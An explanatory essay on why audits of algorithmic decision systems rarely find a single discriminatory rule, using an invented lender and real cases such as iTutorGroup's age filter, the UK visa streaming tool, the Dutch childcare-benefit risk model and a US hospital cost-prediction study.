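# Why audits of algorithmic systems seldom find a "smoking gun": human choices and the difficulty of locating bias

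## What does a "smoking gun" audit look for?

An algorithm audit is an investigation, by insiders or outsiders, of whether a real automated system behaves harmfully or unlawfully. Such systems now play a part in hiring, lending, university admissions and criminal justice. People who suspect a system of discrimination often hope that an audit will find a smoking gun, meaning a single piece of evidence, such as a rule or a variable, that shows by itself that the system discriminates. Auditors sometimes find one, but more often they find a gap between groups that results from a series of ordinary decisions about goals, data and settings.

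Last year, software decided every personal loan application at Millbrook Finance, an invented lender. It approved 600 of 1,000 white applicants (60%) and 180 of 400 Black applicants (45%). A newspaper printed the figures, and an investigator now has to explain them.

The most damning discovery would be a rule that names a group, such as a line of code that deducts points when the applicant is Black. A message in which a manager asks the engineers to score people by postcode to keep Black customers away would be almost as damning, because it would show why the postcode was used even though the software never mentions race. Without either, the investigator has only the pattern, 60% against 45%, and must work out what caused it.

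### How the lender's software reaches a decision

An older version of Millbrook's system might have been a list of hand-written rules, such as refusing anyone who earns under $20,000 or anyone who missed two payments last year. A person chose each rule, and other people could read it and object.

The current system is a learned model, produced by a separate training program. The training program searches the records of past loans for the way of weighing applicants' details that would best have predicted how those loans turned out. The resulting model is a scoring rule that Millbrook applies to new applicants. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, call the two programs the "trainer" and the "screener" and remark that people often overlook the difference. The difference matters a good deal to an investigator. Nobody at Millbrook wrote the model's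 weights, so nobody can explain them as the author of a rule could, but people did decide what data to give the training program and what task to set it.

They chose the target, the measurable outcome that the model learns to predict. Millbrook's was "misses three payments within two years". It could have chosen "costs the company money", and the model would have ranked some applicants differently. They also picked the inputs: income, existing debts, years at the current address and postcode. From these the model calculates each applicant's probability of missing the payments. Finally, someone set the threshold for refusing a loan at a probability of 10% or more, so an applicant at 9.8% gets the loan and one at 10.2% does not. If Millbrook raised the threshold to 12%, it would approve more people, and the gap between the groups might shrink or grow, depending on how many people in each group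 score between 10% and 12%.

Race is not among the inputs. It is a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law restricts decisions. In American lending, these traits include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The model can still pick up information about race. Where Black and white people live in different neighbourhoods, a postcode is a proxy for race, meaning an input that is not itself a protected characteristic but carries information about one. Ordinary inputs can do this jointly even if none does it alone. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that, in a rich enough dataset, an analyst can reconstruct the sensitive trait from the other columns. A proxy may also be useful for innocent reasons. Postcodes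 also carry information about local job losses, so a heavy weight on postcode does not answer the investigator's question.

### A gap and its possible legal meanings

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, whatever its cause. Millbrook's gap of 15 percentage points is a disparity even if every refused applicant was deep in debt.

Disparate treatment is the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. European law has a similar concept called direct discrimination. A line of code that subtracts points from Black applicants' scores would be a clear example.

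Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Europe has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Millbrook's use of postcodes might qualify as disparate impact if it shut out many Black applicants and added little to the predictions' accuracy.

A common way to express the size of a gap is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

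For Black applicants at Millbrook, this ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. In US employment practice, a value below 0.8 prompts scrutiny, but it does not show what caused the disparity. If Millbrook had approved 192 Black applicants instead of 180, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, and the model could have been otherwise identical.

The 0.8 benchmark comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Auditors can still calculate the ratio without the guidelines, but its official standing is now in doubt. The federal government's personnel office dropped the guidelines from its regulations on July 31, 2026, after a Justice Department opinion against them, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, has sent its own plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's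 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Under the CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026, the federal credit statute does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. Two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued on October 29 to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. As long as the rule stands, a pattern in outcomes is less useful to someone bringing a federal credit claim, which makes a smoking gun more important.

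### From housing testers to algorithm audits

Researchers used experiments to test for discrimination long before they audited software. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the idea to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document how people of different races fared. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups had to rely on facts to persuade people. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development funded such tests nationwide. Matched testers, one Black and one white, sought the same kind of home, and researchers compared how agents and landlords treated them. The results showed widespread discrimination against Black renters and buyers and influenced federal policy.

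The method depends on varying one trait and keeping the others the same, which takes a lot of work when the testers are people. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes how Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers in pairs to about 150 car dealerships. Both testers in a pair bargained for the same model. All the testers were 28 to 32 years old and had similar education. They wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and had memorised answers to the questions a dealer was likely to ask. Dealers' final offers were still about $1,100 higher for Black men than for white men.

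Fictional applicants are easier to match than real people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with made-up résumés, some under white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg, others under Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. When paired résumés were otherwise identical, employers were 50% more likely to call applicants with white-sounding names, an advantage equal to about eight extra years of experience.

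A test like this can show that treatment differs, because the résumés are the same and the applicants' qualifications cannot account for the result. It is much weaker at showing why. Some critics of the résumé study asked whether employers were reacting to race or to the social class they inferred from the names. The researchers offered evidence against the class explanation, but the debate has continued. Even if race was the reason, the test does not show whether a recruiter acted on dislike, a guess about customers or a manager's instruction. The car study could show more than most because its design let the researchers compare explanations. They concluded that the dealers themselves were the main source of the difference in treatment, more than the owners or other customers. That conclusion narrows the source to a kind of person but does not identify a particular decision.

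Such tests also cover only part of a process, which Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice". They cite an analysis of more than 100 hiring studies, only 13 of which followed the applicants as far as a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the first call.

In the classic test, applied to Millbrook, the investigator submits two applications that are identical except that one comes from Emily and the other from Lakisha. The model does not use names, so both get the same score. The test finds no difference in treatment, but the 15-point gap is still there. Because the two applications share a postcode, the test cannot detect any effect of postcode, which may be causing the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan also held neighbourhood constant, and for that reason *Testing discrimination in practice* treats their result as a probable underestimate.

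Suppose the investigator then changes the postcode as well, and Lakisha's score gets worse. This shows that postcode affects the score, but the test cannot separate the contributions of the people whose choices led to that result. One person put postcode on the list of inputs, and another chose missed payments as the target. Loan officers made the past decisions that filled the training records, and somebody chose the 10% figure.

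### The main kinds of algorithm audit

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying these methods to software, with internet platforms such as Google and YouTube in mind. They noted that the housing tests of the 1970s measured how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an audit of an algorithm usually targets one company. This makes the audit more like investigative journalism or a prosecution, and the company can be expected to fight back. The paper describes five audit designs.

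| Audit | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the algorithm and reads it | Companies keep it secret, and reading it may reveal little |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects records they agree to share | Without an experiment, causes are hard to infer; memories are unreliable |
| Scraping audit | Sends a platform repeated automated requests and stores the results | May break the platform's terms or computer-misuse law; no random assignment |
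| Sock puppet audit | Writes programs that pose as users with chosen traits | Similar legal risks, plus the objection that it feeds in false data |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many real people to act as testers | Cost |

The researchers thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, in large part because of the legal worries, which reflect American law as they understood it in 2014. The sock puppet audit developed most directly from the use of paired testers.

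Sandvig and colleagues expected little from the code audit, which is what most people picture when they hope for a smoking gun. They wrote that a disclosed algorithm will not contain a line that checks whether a person is white and discriminates if not. Teams of engineers build these systems, and what a system does depends as much on the data it receives as on the code. Their example was Reddit, a discussion site that had published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers read the same code and disagreed in public about what it did, and some ended up feeding data into it to find out. The prediction was too strong, since investigators have found discriminatory rules in a few real systems, but it holds up well as a warning about learned models. Anyone who opens Millbrook's model can see that postcode has a weight, but an investigator also needs to know who lives where to see how that weight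 affects Black applicants.

Researchers have since stretched the word "audit" to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, as Vecchione and colleagues complain. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use and classed 21 as mainly about discrimination. Code auditing still looked underexplored, even though a growing number of influential algorithms had become open source.

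### Scattered choices or recorded choices

Tracing a disparity like Millbrook's to its causes is difficult when no single rule produced it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem attribution and regard it as the heart of discrimination law. They say a gap may arise from a scoring rule that uses the protected trait, a choice of outcome that disadvantages a group, the inputs available, or a rule that predicts its outcome badly. It may also come from outside the system, for example from unequal schools. All of these except the open use of the trait can occur without anyone mentioning race.

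One answer is that responsibility is spread over so many choices that it is a mistake to look for a single one to blame. Each choice at Millbrook may be defensible on its own, and its effect depends on the others. Sandvig and colleagues leaned this way when they suggested that discrimination may be a property of an algorithm and its data in combination. Vecchione and colleagues do too, pointing out that a hiring manager who receives a "fair" shortlist from a computer can reintroduce bias at the next step, which the audit does not cover.

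The other answer is that the choices are written down, so people can examine them. A loan officer who turns someone away can lie about the reason, or may not know the real one. At Millbrook, the target and the list of inputs are on file, and the investigator can change one detail of an application and rerun the model as often as necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore think discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person. They do not think opaque code prevents this, because the investigator can study the training data and test the outputs without reading the code. But they say the law must require companies to keep the training data and other components and open them to examination. Without such safeguards, they expect that detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is now.

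Kleinberg and colleagues also locate the danger in the people who build the system and in their choices of what to predict and which data to use. The two answers disagree about whether an investigator with a complete record of those choices could say how much of the 15 points each one caused, or only that all of them were involved.

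## When can an auditor find discrimination written into the code?

A complete record helps an investigator most when one of the recorded choices was to treat a group differently. Official documents and press reports describe three cases of hard-coded bias, where a person explicitly wrote such treatment into a system's rules: an American recruiter that screened by age and sex, a British visa tool with a list of nationalities, and a Dutch benefits model that scored people on whether they were Dutch. People outside the organisation exposed each case, and as far as the published accounts show, none of them started by reading source code.

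### Age limits in hiring software

iTutorGroup, a set of three linked companies, hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged in a lawsuit that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women above 55 and men above 60 automatically. It said that more than 200 qualified applicants lost the chance of a job this way in early 2020. If the allegation is right, this was a smoking gun in the full sense. The rule used two protected characteristics at once, and nobody would need statistics to interpret it.

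One applicant exposed the discrimination from the outside. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth and the software rejected her. She applied again with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. She used the same method as the housing and résumé tests, with a single pair of applications.

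She complained to the EEOC, which sued in May 2022 after an attempt at conciliation failed. The companies denied the allegations and argued that their tutors were independent contractors, so the age discrimination law did not protect them. The two sides planned to gather evidence first on whether the tutors were employees and then on the rejected candidates, but they settled before reaching the second stage. The companies agreed to pay $365,000 (EEOC, 2023). *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023), which sets out the settlement, includes no admission and no findings of fact.

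The best-known smoking gun in hiring software is an allegation that no court tested. The official descriptions of the rule differ slightly. According to the EEOC's press release, the software rejected women "aged 55 or older", while according to the decree it rejected women "over the age of 55". Reading the code would show whether it rejected women who were exactly 55.

Deleting this rule would probably have ended most of the harm. The woman got her interview as soon as the birth date changed, so nothing else in her application had caused the rejection. The decree takes the same approach by forbidding the companies to ask for a date of birth before making a job offer, although they may ask whether an applicant is over 18. The companies had stopped hiring in the United States by the time they settled, but the decree also requires them to train staff and to interview the rejected applicants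 if they resume hiring there.

### A list of nationalities for visas

The British Home Office sorted visa applications with software it called a streaming tool. It gave each applicant a red, yellow or green risk rating, which played a major part in the outcome, according to Computer Weekly (2020). The Home Office admitted that it had a list of countries it was more likely to treat as a risk, but did not name them. The legal non-profit Foxglove said in a statement carried by EIN, an immigration law network, that people of the listed nationalities automatically received a red rating.

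The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that Foxglove represented, took the Home Office to court, arguing that the use of nationality was direct discrimination on grounds of race. It also objected to the tool's reuse of its own results, as its barristers set out in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Applicants from a suspect country were more likely to be refused a visa. The high refusal rate gave the Home Office a reason to keep that country on the list, which led to more refusals. The charity added that a red rating encouraged officials to look for evidence that confirmed it.

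No judge ruled on any of this. In a letter of 3 August 2020, the government's lawyers said the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office still rejected the charge of racial discrimination, HuffPost UK reported. It admitted that the list existed, but the account of the list's effect on applicants comes mainly from the people who sued.

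It is less certain that deleting the list of nationalities solved the problem here. In the interim process, officials were to ignore nationality and sort most applicants by personal attributes such as evidence of previous travel, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. But a person's travel history depends partly on which countries have let them in. Someone from a listed country was more likely to have been refused a British visa, and so to have less travel to show. The list could therefore have continued to affect such applicants after the Home Office dropped it.

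### Points for nationality in a Dutch benefits model

In the Dutch case, staff chose the trait, but a program set its weight during training. The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households. From 2013 to 2019, it used a risk classification model to select applications for a caseworker to check by hand before payment.

Staff gave the training program examples of correct and incorrect applications and several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The program measured how well each indicator separated correct applications from incorrect ones. It then produced a scorecard, a list of points for each possible answer. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1, and the 100 applications with the highest scores went to caseworkers.

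One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). On the May 2018 scorecard, applicants who were not Dutch got 8 points and Dutch applicants got minus 1. Someone with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. The director of the benefits office said that nationality alone could not produce a high score, which required a combination of indicators.

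The government explained the choice in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). A criminal group had been bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names, and the fraud became a political issue while staff were building the model. Staff had also noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

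Outsiders noticed the results long before anyone published a scorecard. Dutch News (2019) reported that a daycare centre in Almere realised half its parents had lost their benefit and nearly all of those had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had seen that an official was keeping records on parents with two nationalities. When the data protection authority asked about such tips in July 2017, the tax authority answered that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. The regulator's inspectors then visited the office, questioned staff and demanded the scorecards. Caseworkers could not have told them whether nationality played a part, because the system did not show caseworkers why it had selected a case.

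The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, but it did not find enough evidence to call it racial discrimination. It later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. The wider scandal, in which officials wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros, had already brought down the government in 2021. *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that the regulator thought "very little has changed" since then in how government agencies use algorithms.

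An auditor who had searched the benefits system for the word "nationality" would have found lawful uses as well as the unlawful one, and would have had to separate them. Entitlement to the benefit depends partly on whether a foreign parent lives in the country lawfully, and the regulator accepted that the office needed to know nationality to check this.

### What deletion changed for Dutch parents

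The benefits office deleted the indicator in October 2018, well before the regulator's ruling. When staff retrained the model, they found that nationality no longer improved its predictions of errors. The government says this was because foreign applicants were making fewer mistakes, thanks to clearer guidance and a better application form. The remaining indicators may also have already carried the same information as nationality. If so, deleting it would have changed the scores very little.

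Removing nationality from the model completely would still have left other checks in place. In *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) measured how those checks affected different groups. It used the records of everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and in 2018 to compare people of foreign origin with people of Dutch origin. Its foreign-origin group was broader than the group the model penalised because it also included dual nationals and people who had come to the country after 1989.

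| Type of check or decision | How it chose people | Times more often for people of foreign origin, 2014 | Same figure, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | Several dozen indicators, including Dutch nationality until October 2018 | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| High-benefit check | Size of the benefit | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Organised-fraud team | Tips about fraud, followed by database searches | 16.10 | Team disbanded |
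| "Intent or gross negligence" label | Judgment that the parent was seriously at fault | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The high-benefit check is the most informative comparison because it selected applications by the amount of money involved, yet people of foreign origin were selected for it 5.6 times more often in 2014. This may be because low-income families receive the highest benefits. The institute was looking for differences at this stage, not trying to explain them, so it did not adjust the figures for income or family size. The figures also cannot show how deleting nationality affected the model, because nationality was still on the scorecard for most of 2018. But they do show large gaps in parts of the process that the deletion could not have affected.

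Staff in the organised-fraud team searched records by nationality without using the risk model. In January 2014 they called up the records of every recent applicant with Ghanaian nationality. They noted that they had found no link between nationality and misuse, and that a connection with a particular place was more likely. A month later they ran a similar search for Bulgarians. An audit confined to the model would have missed both searches.

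The harm also depended on what happened to a family after the office selected it. In its letter, the ministry acknowledges that the office applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could lead to a large demand for repayment. Officials lost some of the documents that parents sent in, and some new applicants waited months for money. Parents whom the office labelled grossly negligent could not get a repayment plan based on income. The number of manual checks depended on how many caseworkers were free, so deleting the nationality line would have moved other families into the top 100, and they would have faced the same treatment. Deletion would have spread the harm differently, and perhaps more fairly, but only a change in the recovery policy could have made it much smaller.

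The regulator suggested that the office could have replaced the indicator with a question about whether the applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or came from elsewhere and had a valid residence permit. Everyone who fails that test is still a foreigner, so some disparity would remain, but the new question is directly relevant to whether the person is entitled to the money.

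### Where a learned model keeps its rule

Staff decided that the training program should use nationality, and the program derived the 8 points on the Dutch scorecard from past applications. No programmer wrote that number into the code. The program recalculated it as new examples came in, and nationality's influence shrank over the years although nobody rewrote the rule.

In a hand-written system like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used, the source code contains the rule for deciding about people, but in a learned system it mostly contains instructions for training. Millbrook's instructions might fill a page: load the records of past loans, find the weights that best predict missed payments, and save them to a file. A second lender could run the same code on its own records and get a model that treats applicants quite differently. An auditor who reads the code learns how Millbrook builds models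 but very little about whom it turns down, because the saved weights determine how the model behaves.

Weights are sometimes easy to read. The Dutch scorecard was a table with a line for each indicator, so the regulator could easily see the nationality line once it had the table. Other models combine thousands or millions of weights, and an auditor cannot tell from any one of them what it contributes to a decision.

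### Reading the code or checking the results

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argued that publishing a system's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that the system is fair. Legal scholars had long called for automated decisions to be more transparent, and publishing the code had seemed the obvious way to achieve this.

"Accountable Algorithms" argues that publishing a program's source code is not enough, because most people cannot read code and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. With a learned model, the code shows the training method but not the rule learned from the data. An auditor can learn more by testing the program on sample inputs, but nobody can try every possible input. An applicant also cannot tell from published code whether the organisation used a different rule or an official singled them out on a whim.

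They also described the drawbacks of disclosure. Tax cheats could study the rule for selecting audits and use it to avoid being audited. An organisation may have to reveal private financial or medical details to explain a particular decision.

Kroll and colleagues thought disclosure unnecessary because computer science offers other ways to check a system. Before it makes any decisions, an organisation can publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal calculated from the rule. The seal reveals nothing about the rule but will no longer match if anyone alters the rule. The organisation can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the sealed rule produced a given decision, while still keeping the rule secret. This lets outsiders confirm that it applied the same rule to everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. The organisation has to design the system for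 this from the start, and as an example they work through a redesign of the lottery the US government uses to give out some immigrant visas.

Procedural regularity is valuable, but it doesn't rule out discrimination. Software that rejects every woman over 55 is procedurally regular. Kroll and colleagues accept this and treat discrimination as a separate and harder problem. It is harder partly because a programmer needs an exact definition of fairness, which the law seldom supplies.

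In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) accepted that source code can be uninformative but objected to relying on technical safeguards instead. The causes of bias often lie outside the code, for example in skewed records or a poorly chosen target, and even a flawless program will reproduce the resulting bias. Someone therefore has to examine how the decisions themselves affect different groups.

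Suppose a hiring model trained on biased records rates women as weak candidates. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues suggested that the employer hire some people at random, including some with low scores, see how they perform, and update the model. Kim answered that this only works if the employer can measure performance fairly. If biased supervisors write the evaluations, the randomly hired women will get poor ones too. If harassment or a lack of mentors holds women back in that workplace, they may actually perform worse. In either case, the new data will seem to confirm the model's low ratings of women. The remedy would also be hard to use in criminal courts, since few judges would agree to release defendants at random.

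The real cases support both sides. The iTutorGroup applicant found the discrimination by submitting a second application, without seeing any code, which fits the view that disclosure is often unnecessary. A search for a nationality rule would have missed the large gaps that the Dutch institute found in a check that selected people by the size of their benefit, which fits Kim's view. But statistics on outcomes could not have shown that the risk model gave points for nationality. The regulator needed the scorecards for that, and it had to demand them because the tax authority's own account had been wrong. The case is good evidence for letting a regulator see a model's inputs and weights, which is different from publishing the source code. It is a separate question whether such access would let an auditor trace a disparity back to particular decisions.

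### A disparity with no mention of race

A model simpler than Millbrook's shows how much a search of the code can miss. Its only rule, which fits on one line, approves everyone who lives in district N and refuses everyone who lives in district S.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply. In group A, 80% live in N, and in group B, 20% do.

approval rate of a group = (share living in N × 100%) + (share living in S × 0%)

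The model approves 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. The approval rates are 80% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, far below the 0.8 benchmark.

An auditor who searches the code for "race", or for the name of either group, finds nothing. Suppose the application form has a field for race, which the lender keeps for its statistics. The auditor switches that field from A to B, or from B to A, in all 2,000 applications and runs the model again. No decision changes, because the model does not use the field, just as Millbrook's does not use names. The same test caught iTutorGroup because its software used the field that the applicant altered.

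A more careful auditor might compare the two groups within each district. The model approves 100% of both groups in N and 0% of both in S, so the auditor would report equality in each district, even though the overall ratio would still be 0.25.

The disparity depends on where people live as well as on the rule, and the code contains only the rule. If half of each group lived in N, the same line of code would approve 50% of each, and the ratio would be 1. A proof that the model did not use race, one of the guarantees Kroll and colleagues discuss, would be correct in both towns.

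An auditor who searched for "district" would find the line at once, and data on where each group lives would explain the 0.25. As with Millbrook's postcodes, the auditor would still not know why the rule was there. The code would be the same whether a manager had chosen district N to keep group B out or a training program had produced the rule because borrowers in S had missed more payments.

### Why removing one input may change little

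Suppose past records do show more missed payments in S. The lender, embarrassed by the ratio, deletes the district from its data and retrains the model. The data still include the branch where each person applied. Most people use the branch near their home, so 90% of N's residents and 10% of S's applied at the north branch. The retrained model approves everyone who applied there.

group A: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 74%
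group B: (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 26%

The ratio has gone from 0.25 to 0.35. The lender has removed the proxy and kept most of the disparity.

It could delete the branch too, but weaker inputs can together replace it. Suppose the data also include the nearest cash machine, the employer's address and the first digits of a home telephone number, and that each independently indicates the right district for 80% of people. A model that follows the majority of the three will place 89.6% of people in the right district, which is almost as accurate as using the branch.

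| What the model uses | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Branch | 74% | 26% | 0.35 |
| Three weaker inputs together | 74% | 26% | 0.36 |
| One weaker input | 68% | 32% | 0.47 |

Each deletion reduces the model's accuracy somewhat and narrows the gap a little. Even with only one weak input left, the ratio is still far from 0.8.

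The same reasoning explains why banning protected characteristics does not remove disparities. Kim points out that such a ban is easy to put into effect but does little, because proxies remain. The Dutch government's letter indicates what those proxies could have been in the benefits model. The 1,000 childcare benefit applications with the highest risk scores included a disproportionate number from people without Dutch nationality, people in cities, single parents, and households with an income under €20,000. Many applicants in this group also had several children in care, for many hours and far from home. If some of these traits were more common among foreign parents, the model could still give those parents higher risk scores after nationality was removed. The ministry thought the population's make-up explained part of the pattern, but it could not rule out bias in the model as well.

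A ban can also make disparities harder to find. Nobody can calculate a ratio of 0.25 without knowing which applicants belong to group B. Kim notes that some methods for making a model fairer need the same information. A lender that refuses to record race may therefore find it harder to detect and correct a disparity.

Deleting an input works in some cases, depending on why the input mattered. Suppose a manager wrote the district rule by hand, and people in S repay their loans just as well as people in N. Once the lender deletes the rule and trains a model on the repayment records, the branch and the telephone number don't improve the predictions, and the gap that the rule caused disappears. The allegation against iTutorGroup describes such a rule. But if the records do show more missed payments in S, every substitute for the district improves the predictions a little, and the training program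 will give it weight as long as missed payments remain the target.

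## How can the choice of goal create bias?

Training a model requires a measurable target, but the people who order the model usually start with an aim that nobody can measure. Millbrook wants creditworthy customers, and a hospital wants to find the patients who need help. Somebody has to choose a column in a database to represent that aim. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on fairness at each stage of building a model, gives the example of a lender that defines "creditworthiness" as the probability of a missed payment.

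Missed payments and unpaid loans are both sensible measures of whether a borrower is "good for the money", but the choice between them can favour one group even when every record is correct. Suppose that 12 of every 100 Black borrowers at Millbrook missed three payments, compared with 8 of every 100 white borrowers, but that 4 of every 100 in each group never repaid their loans. Perhaps more of the Black borrowers had irregular wages and caught up later. A model trained on missed payments will tend to score Black applicants as riskier, provided that inputs such as postcode carry information about race. A model trained on unpaid loans has no such difference to learn.

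*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes three ways a target can produce a disparity. Its example is an employer who wants "good" salespeople and settles for predicting sales figures. First, the outcome may be more common in one group, as missed payments are at Millbrook. Second, the records may measure the outcome less accurately for some people. For example, police data show arrests, so if officers arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests will overstate crime by Black people. Testing the model will not expose this, because the test data contain the same error. Third, the available inputs may predict the outcome well for one group and badly for another, which gives the second group more wrong decisions.

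### How a car-finance team settled on a target

Passi and Barocas studied how teams choose targets in practice. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company from June to November 2017 and carried out more than 50 interviews. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor or short credit histories who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. A manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

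CarCorp staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the particular dealer would finance, which turned the task into matching people to dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had almost no data to train on.

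The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people who scored above 500 were much more likely to get finance, so the team defined a good lead as someone above that score. The model would learn from the leads with known ranges and classify the rest. Many leads fell in a range that included the cutoff, such as 476 to 525, and for these the best model did little better than chance. Free tax statistics by zip code did not help. The team decided against buying better data because it could not tell in advance whether the data would be useful, and the company halted the project two months later.

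The two versions of the task would have treated applicants differently. Matching gives nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, while a cut-off at 500 could hide everyone below it, including people some dealers would have financed. But matching isn't obviously fairer, because it repeats the dealers' existing preferences, while under a cut-off dealers might see customers they would otherwise have ignored.

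The team never explicitly debated any of this. The choice of target depended on the available data, the price of more data and the difficulty of the prediction. CarCorp is only one company, and its model never reached customers, so the case shows how people choose a target but not the harm it can do. Passi and Barocas did see similar dynamics in several other projects there.

### Medical cost as a stand-in for need

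The best-known measurement of such harm comes from American hospitals. Many health systems give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use commercial software to decide who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model with records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The industry estimated at the time that such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

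The model used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had the model's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients who had the same scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients.

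They then made the same comparison for cost, and the gap almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The model was built to predict spending, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted their costs accurately would understate how ill they were.

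All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other research on why Black patients receive less care. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. The study did not measure how much each factor contributed.

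### What a different target changed for patients

The researchers estimated the effect on the programme by simulating swaps between patients. They took a white patient just above the 97th percentile and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

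This often-quoted figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health, which nobody can know in advance. A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own data, leaving out race and changing only the target between them.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
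|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The models were much more alike in other respects, and each predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. A developer who checked would have found that cost was, on the whole, a good guide to health, and might have looked no further.

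Doctors did not correct the difference. Black patients were 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

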